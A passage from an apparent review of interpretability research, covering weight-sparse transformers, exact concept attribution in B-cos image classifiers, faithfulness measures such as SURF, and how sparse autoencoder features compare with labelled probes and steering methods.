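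Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues therefore expected the complete model to close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. Instead, they hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's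 unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. But a bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this approach brings back the approximation that training a sparse network was meant to avoid.

Making an existing model sparser takes less compute than training a sparse one from the start. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) sparsified the attention connections of models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models kept their original loss with about 0.4% of those connections, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections than in the original models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and factorises its weights into sparse matrices.

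### Are the small circuits real?

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reproduced the main result but found that the circuit search can also find circuits for tasks the model never learned. One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 units got this right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units. Some units also changed their role when the rest of the network was removed. For example, one detected questions only in the reduced network.

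Drori blames the search method, not sparse training, for unfaithful circuits. The search rewards any set of units that gives the right answer, even if the complete model reaches that answer differently. Drori also set the units outside the circuit to zero, whereas OpenAI set them to their averages. Using zero gives smaller but possibly less faithful circuits, so the problem may be milder in OpenAI's circuits. The bracket example is still better evidence than the 16-fold difference in size, because the complete model made the predicted mistake.

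Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the search by studying one weight at a time. They remove a weight and have a language model write a short rule for where the predictions change. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%. On new text, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. In OpenAI's model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and some of them matter only for numbers with one, two or three digits.

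Such a rule predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights had no reliable rule, although the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and so could not capture anything more abstract.

### Tracing concepts back to pixels

All the sparse language models above leave it to experiments to determine how much a unit contributes to an output. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, built an image classifier in which one can calculate this exactly. It consists of B-cos layers, an existing design without bias terms. A B-cos unit whose weight vector w has length 1 outputs

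(w · x) × |cos(w, x)|^(B−1).

With B = 2, w = (0.8, 0.6) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is their product, 4.608. Each input's effective weight is its weight in w times 0.96. Multiplying each input by its effective weight gives a contribution of 2.304 for both, and the two contributions sum exactly to the output. Every layer works this way, so multiplying the layers' effective weights together gives the exact contribution of any pixel or intermediate unit to the final score.

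Parchami-Araghi and colleagues insert a sparse autoencoder, whose encoder has no biases, between two layers of a pretrained B-cos network and pass only the autoencoder's reconstruction to the later layers. The classifier doesn't receive the part of the activations that the autoencoder misses. Each class score is therefore exactly a sum of concept contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly a sum of pixel contributions. In one photograph, an early-layer concept for yellow supplies 4.3% of the score for "school bus". They trained only the autoencoder, so the concepts were not in the network from the start. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by less than 3%.

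The C²-score measures whether a concept responds to the same thing in different images. It uses the vision model DINOv2 because human labels for parts of objects lacked many of the concepts, such as a ship's mast. For each image, it averages DINOv2's features over the pixels that activate the concept, giving more weight to pixels that contribute more. The score is the average cosine similarity of these averaged features across images, minus the same average for a random concept. The autoencoder's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the B-cos network's own channels, its counterpart to neurons.

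In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the interpretability of 200 of the concepts and 60 of the channels on a five-point scale. They found the concepts much more interpretable than the channels in both early and late layers. Highlighting the pixels that activated a concept raised ratings by about half a point for early-layer concepts that had scored 2.5 or lower without highlighting, though some of these would probably have scored higher the second time anyway. The ratings measure whether people thought they could see a meaning, but not whether they agreed on what it was.

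### What does an exact sum guarantee?

A concept's exact contribution to the output can differ from the effect of removing it. In the B-cos example, the first input contributed 2.304. Setting it to zero reduces the dot product to 2.4 and the cosine to 0.6, so the output falls by 3.168, to 1.44. The drop is larger than the contribution because removing one input also changes the effective weight of the other. The same is true of self-explaining networks, where the relevances depend on the whole input. In both, the contributions add up to the current output, but finding the effect of removing a concept requires running the network again.

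FaCT's contributions are still a good guide to which concepts matter. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts in order of contribution, class scores and accuracy fell faster than with earlier measures of importance. In one of the earlier layers, removing just a few concepts made accuracy collapse, because those concepts contribute to the score of every image. It is hard to see, though, what visible property such a concept could stand for.

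In language models, the guarantee covers only the part of the network that the designers constrained. For example, the Wikipedia model steered towards football had codes in its attention heads but none in its feed-forward layers, so information could reach the output without passing through a code.

The names given to these concepts are as uncertain as those of any other features. FaCT can show that a photograph of basketball players was misclassified as volleyball partly because of concepts that the two sports share. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe one of these concepts as a person with a shirt and another as limbs, while an automatic naming method called them "rugby" and "flexible". The concepts' contributions add up to the same score whichever names are used.

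## Does the network use the concepts that were extracted?

A network such as FaCT is designed so that its concept contributions add up to the output. Most concept explanations instead describe an existing network that was not designed this way. Researchers then have to measure whether the concepts reproduce the network's output, and use interventions to test whether the network uses them in its computation.

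### Recomputing the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, define faithfulness as the average difference, over many images, between the network's output and an output computed from the explanation alone. The function that computes the second output is called the surrogate.

The explanations they study give each image a score for every concept and give each class an importance for every concept. Their measure, SURF (short for Surrogate Faithfulness), multiplies the two and adds up the results:

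ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ × pᵢₖ,

where pᵢₖ is the score of concept k in the explanation for class i and αᵢₖ is its importance. Suppose the explanation for "crow" has a score of 3 for black plumage, with an importance of 2, and a score of 1 for a heavy bill, with an importance of 1. The surrogate's crow score is 6 + 1 = 7. If the network's own crow score is 8, the error for that class is 1.

The surrogate has to be this simple because a reader must do the same calculation to get from the explanation to the prediction. Earlier tests used surrogates that no reader could follow. The test for ICE, a method based on matrix factorisation, rebuilds the layer's activations from the concept scores and passes them through the network's own final layer. The test for another method, ConceptSHAP, trains a new two-layer network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations. Neither test uses the importances,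 so replacing the importances shown to users with random ones would not change the score.

Kumar and Ahuja confirmed this on an image classifier with about 100 classes. They began with a perfect explanation, which used the final layer's weights as concepts and importances. Both SURF and the ICE test correctly reported no error. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and the ICE test still reported no error. When they randomised the concept directions as well, one version of the ConceptSHAP surrogate agreed with the network's top class on 97.6% of images, compared with only 9% for the perfect explanation. A trained surrogate can extract a layer's information even from random concept scores, as in the "pizza" and "violin" example.

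### Agreeing on the top class is not enough

SURF also showed that the most common measure of success, how often the surrogate and the network choose the same class, can miss large errors in the rest of the surrogate's output. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still chose the same class as the network for 97.5% of images, but the rank correlation between its class scores and the network's fell from 1 to 0.13.

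Kumar and Ahuja measure error over all classes, once on the raw class scores and once on the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities and the surrogate's. If the network gives crow a probability of 0.9 and raven 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, even though both choose crow. With random importances, the probability error was 0.862 out of a maximum of 1.

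They then tested seven methods that find concepts without labels, allowing each of them five concepts per class.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
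| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |

The sparse autoencoder did best, but its surrogate still put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Four of the methods look almost perfect if one checks only the top class. Apart from the sparse autoencoder, most methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so their crow concepts are poor for estimating how little a photograph of a piano resembles a crow. The sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary from all the images, which probably explains much of its lead.

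On two other image classifiers, the sparse autoencoder again had the smallest probability error, but it chose the network's top class only 62% and 72% of the time. In predicting facial attributes, MCD, which represents a concept as a subspace instead of a single direction, was more faithful than the sparse autoencoder. For a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, while the network's own error was about five years.

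These dictionaries were also unusually small. The one for object classification had 505 directions, with five active at a time, while those in earlier sections had thousands or millions. Adding concepts helped the sparse autoencoder at first, but then its error fluctuated.

SURF's biggest limitation is that it works only on a network's final layer, where the class scores are weighted sums. The path from an earlier layer to the output is nonlinear, so no simple surrogate can be expected to approximate it accurately. Most sparse autoencoders for language models are attached to earlier layers.

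### Deleting concepts, or keeping only a few

Many researchers delete concepts instead of using a surrogate. They consider an explanation's ranking of concepts faithful if removing the highest-ranked ones damages the prediction most. Kumar and Ahuja consider this unreliable for two reasons. First, nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly. Painting part of an image grey or setting a score to zero may leave some of the concept in place or disturb others. Second, deletion can produce images or activations unlike any that occurred in training, and the network's behaviour on these may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photographs.

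Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, use a pair of deletion tests called sufficiency and comprehensiveness. They trained one dictionary on the activations of three vision models, and trained a linear classifier for each model. For each image, they ranked the latents by their contribution to the correct class's score. They then kept only the top k latents, or removed only those:

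sufficiency = (full − kept)/|full|

comprehensiveness = (full − removed)/|full|.

Here "full" is the class score with all latents included. If the latents contribute 10 to the score in total and the top ten latents contribute 7 of that, keeping only the top ten gives a sufficiency of 0.3, and removing them gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good.

The two numbers are nearly the same measurement rather than independent evidence. The decoder and the classifier only add contributions together, so apart from the classifier's constant term, the two numbers always sum to 1 when the full score is positive. How often the predicted class stays the same is more informative, because it also depends on the other classes. The prediction matched the full dictionary's for 62 to 88% of images with only the top ten shared concepts, and for 26 to 48% without them.

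A few concepts account for most of a prediction, but the prediction comes from a classifier that Zhu and Luo trained themselves, which takes the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations as input. That reconstruction explained about 60% of the variance in the activations. The tests cannot detect anything that the vision models use but the dictionary leaves out.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

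By Kumar and Ahuja's criterion, loss recovered, the standard test in language models, also relies on a surrogate. This surrogate is enormously complex because it consists of all the network's later layers. A high score shows that the reconstruction contains what those layers need, but not that a person could work out the prediction from the active features. The appendix to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* adds that such measures are useful for ranking dictionaries but don't measure how faithful a dictionary is in absolute terms.

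These measures are also averages over ordinary text, so a reconstruction can lose information that matters only occasionally without much effect on them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found an example in 2025. They trained linear probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model, then trained the same kind of probe on a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of those activations. The two performed almost identically on familiar kinds of prompt. On new kinds, the probe trained on reconstructions scored 0.04 to 0.05 points lower, so the reconstructions had lost some information about harmful intent.

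Better reconstruction does not reliably produce more useful features. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a design that reconstructs activations more accurately than the autoencoder it starts from, but probes that read all the latents averaged 93.7% accuracy across eight tasks with both autoencoders.

### Keeping the error term

Intervening on a feature requires some care with whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose that an activation is 10 along some direction, and the reconstruction is 8, of which one feature contributes 3. If researchers switch that feature off and insert the new reconstruction, the activation drops to 5. Two of the five lost units have nothing to do with the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding the error back:

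h′ = h + D(z′ − z),

where h is the original activation, D the dictionary, and z and z′ the latents before and after the edit. The activation then drops from 10 to 7, which is the feature's own contribution.

Even a clean edit can wrongly suggest that the network does not use a feature, or that it does. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, removing one leaves the answer unchanged, although the network uses both. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention works by opening a pathway that the network does not normally use.

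Two numbers are enough to reproduce the counterexample. The first tracks a concept and is 1 for one text and −1 for another, but the later layers ignore it. The output equals the second number, which is 0 on all ordinary text. The activations are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the output is 0 for both texts. Suppose a researcher replaces the first text's component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the second text's. The first activation becomes (0, −1), and the output changes from 0 to −1. This change wrongly suggests that the network reads the concept from the diagonal direction, when the later layers ignore the concept.

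### Finding the features that matter

Researchers usually choose which features to intervene on by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show that this can fail badly. Given "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Switching off the feature that a statistical method ranked first for the task barely changed this probability, while switching off the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this prompt as an illustration after the main analysis, so it is not evidence of what typically happens, but they also prove that the problem is general.

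Observation alone can't show whether a network's output depends on something that never varies. If an activation coordinate equals 5 on every prompt, for example, an intervention that sets it to 0 might change the output completely or not at all. More generally, two networks can behave identically on every natural prompt and still react differently to the same edit.

Guo and colleagues instead use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each activation changes. The predicted effect of an edit is

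α = E[Δ · ∇F],

the edit Δ multiplied by the gradient of the output F and averaged over prompts. If switching off a feature moves the activation by −3 along its direction, and the output rises by 0.02 per unit in that direction, the predicted effect is −0.06. Calculating the gradient takes one backward pass through the network per prompt.

Across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted whether switching off a feature would raise or lower the output in 91 to 97% of the cases where it had any effect. Linear probes were right in only 17 to 35%. This is worse than chance, probably because the probes read only the last token and so predict no change for a feature that was active only on earlier tokens. The probes' predictions were also far too large, with coefficients typically more than a hundred times the effect of a small edit.

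In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between association and effect when they studied written reasoning. They recorded which features were active when a language model answered a question directly, and which were active when it wrote out its reasoning first. When they removed the features active in both cases from the direct answer, the probability of that answer fell considerably. Removing the same number of other features, chosen at random, barely changed it.

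The overlap between the two sets barely predicted the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median alignment, 54% had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The shared features may matter partly because they are strongly active, since removing the same number of the most active features did slightly more damage. Some of the drop could also occur because deleting so much of the activation at once gives the later layers inputs unlike those they received in training.

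### From features to circuits

Ablating a single feature shows that it affects the output, but not how. Sparse feature circuits are meant to trace the steps in between. The method uses gradients like those above to estimate the effects of many features in different parts of a model, then keeps the features that matter for a given task and the connections between them. It also includes the dictionaries' reconstruction errors as separate parts of the circuit. If these errors matter for the task, part of the computation is not described by any named concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the estimated connections are only candidates, so researchers still have to intervene on a feature and check that the next one changes as predicted.

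Sam Marks, one of the method's developers, considers an experiment on gender bias especially telling. A classifier predicts people's professions from short biographies, but in its training data profession is closely tied to gender. The researchers looked through the features in its circuit and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. This reduced the bias without requiring examples in which gender and profession vary separately. The only other technique Marks knows of that can do this is a concept bottleneck. He also acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

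An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer transforms them. A transcoder learns to predict a layer's output from its input through sparse features, so researchers can trace connections through the layer. It also has an error term, which is the part of the layer's output it fails to predict.

A transcoder that matches a layer's output on every input could still get the mechanism wrong, because the layer may use different intermediate variables. For example, (a + b)² and a² + 2ab + b² are always equal, but the first squares a sum while the second adds three products. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a DeepMind researcher, made a related point in his discussion with Marks. He values newer work on transcoders that span several layers partly because it allows manual corrections and no longer assumes that the features are the network's true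 variables.

### Do labelled probes work better?

If sparse features were a network's own concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should be accurate and generalise well. Several groups tested this by comparing such classifiers with linear probes, which are trained on labelled data and need very little compute.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on sparse features have an advantage in difficult conditions, such as scarce data or corrupted labels. These probes did best on some datasets, but with many datasets and methods, some wins will occur by chance. The researchers therefore tested whether adding the probes to a set of ordinary methods improved results over using that set alone, and found no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recall being "initially tricked by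 promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

The choice of baseline also explains part of the disagreement in the literature. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare the results of Kantamneni and colleagues with a study favourable to sparse features, in which the competing classifiers read only the last token. A sparse-feature probe that pools information from the whole text clearly outperforms a last-token probe, but much of this advantage disappears when the ordinary probe can do the same.

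Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests because they thought it would favour sparse features. They expected an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data, and a probe limited to a few meaningful features to ignore them. The test set contained new kinds of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals) and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to write a dangerous-sounding text in capitals.

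The ordinary probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single sparse feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on the new prompts, although the researchers had predicted they would do better. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. Because of these results and other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

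*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a similar gap in a physics model. A probe trained on labelled data predicted with an AUC of 0.925 how accurately the direction of a neutrino event could be reconstructed, but no single sparse feature passed the researchers' tests for that property. The autoencoder did separate two other properties that principal component analysis merged into one direction.

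### A fair test?

Marks disputes what the probing experiments show about sparse autoencoders. He thinks that even a perfect dictionary that captured every concept might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers in general do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and there was never a strong reason to expect that. The DeepMind researchers reply that harmful intent is the sort of concept one would want a dictionary to contain. A small gap would not have worried them, but a large one suggests that either the dictionary missed the concept or the network doesn't have it.

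Another reader in the same discussion raised an objection that seems better to me if the aim is to understand the network. The network may have its own notion of harmfulness, which agrees with the human labels 98% of the time. A labelled probe finds the human notion and scores higher, but the network's own notion would better predict what the network will do. This reader suggested using features to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, rather than to predict the labels.

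Probing with human labels mostly tests how well a direction matches its label, so even the probe with the best score may have found a direction that the network doesn't use in its computation.

### Steering a model's answers

Steering is a more direct test, because it changes the activations and shows the effect on what the model writes. In AxBench (Wu et al., 2025), a model is given ordinary instructions while an intervention pushes it towards a concept, such as baseball. A judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, as when an answer ignores the instruction and just repeats "baseball".

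On AxBench, simple baselines beat sparse features, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) calls the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, since the model was trained to follow instructions.

Critics of the result mostly blame the choice of features. AxBench chose features whose published descriptions matched the concept, but those descriptions are based on what activates a feature, not on how it affects the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the score. In one layer, sparse features then beat every other method that edits activations, and in another they reached 90.7% of the best method's score. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* also reports gains in three models from choosing features by how they change the model's confidence in its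 next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that statistical correlation alone is not the best way to choose features, and links this to splitting. The features most similar to a labelled probe's direction steer about equally well, so a method that picks only the top few misses useful parts of the concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published feature descriptions with human labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts, and matched each feature to the tag it predicted best. They also removed features with little effect on the output and tuned the intervention strength separately for each feature. The resulting score came close to the one AxBench published for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights, but was still below prompting's.

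This makes the features usable but removes much of the reason for using them, because the method now needs labelled data to find the right one. The comparison also favours the features, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested concepts that the dictionary was known to contain. The dictionary may not contain the particular concept that someone needs.

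In 2026, sparse features can still perform much worse than labelled directions in direct comparisons. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark that tests methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. One method subtracts the average activation for other languages from the average for the chosen one, and adds the difference to the model's activations. It scored 84.5, while the same method applied to sparse features scored 42.3. The two used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

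### What the features found that nobody had labelled

Sparse features have given their best results in cases where nobody knew what to look for. While preparing their experiment on harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, but the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. An ordinary probe would have done so with no visible sign, and the researchers doubt they would have noticed the flaw from probes alone.

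The researchers used the sparse features to correct the data before the final comparison. This helped the ordinary probe, which would presumably have generalised less well without the correction.

Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One feature predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because many of the labels were wrong. But they could also find such faults without a sparse autoencoder, for example by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and reading the passages it scores highest. In the question-mark case, this would probably have turned up many questions.

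These examples date from 2025, and they reveal more about faults in datasets than about networks. In October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommended starting with a labelled probe when the target is known, and trying simple directions before training a dictionary when the aim is to control the output. They see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders when one set of features can serve many different questions, or when the aim is discovery. Marks attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems. He expects more from cases like the biographies, where people know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it.

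### The same tests on a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck passes most of these tests by design. If its final layer is linear, the surrogate in SURF performs the same calculation as that layer, so the error is zero. The weights also give the exact effect of every correction, as in the knee example. For sparse features, by contrast, even gradients sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong. A concept bottleneck also has no error term that bypasses the concepts, unless the designers add a side channel.

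None of this explains how the model gets from pixels to concepts. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues note that attempts to trace a bottleneck's concepts back to the image have often cast doubt on those concepts. Someone who wants to know how the bottleneck computed a high score for "black wings" faces the same problem as someone with an unexplained classifier, and might well train a sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck.

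A network that predicts professions from biographies may still use gender after researchers try to remove it, whether they use a concept bottleneck or sparse features. In a bottleneck with a concept for gender, a designer can set that concept's weights to zero, but the scores for other concepts may leak gender to the final layer. With sparse features, researchers can switch off every feature that looks gendered, but information about gender may remain in the reconstruction error or in a more specific feature that has absorbed it. In both cases, they have to change the gender in a set of biographies and see whether the predicted profession changes.
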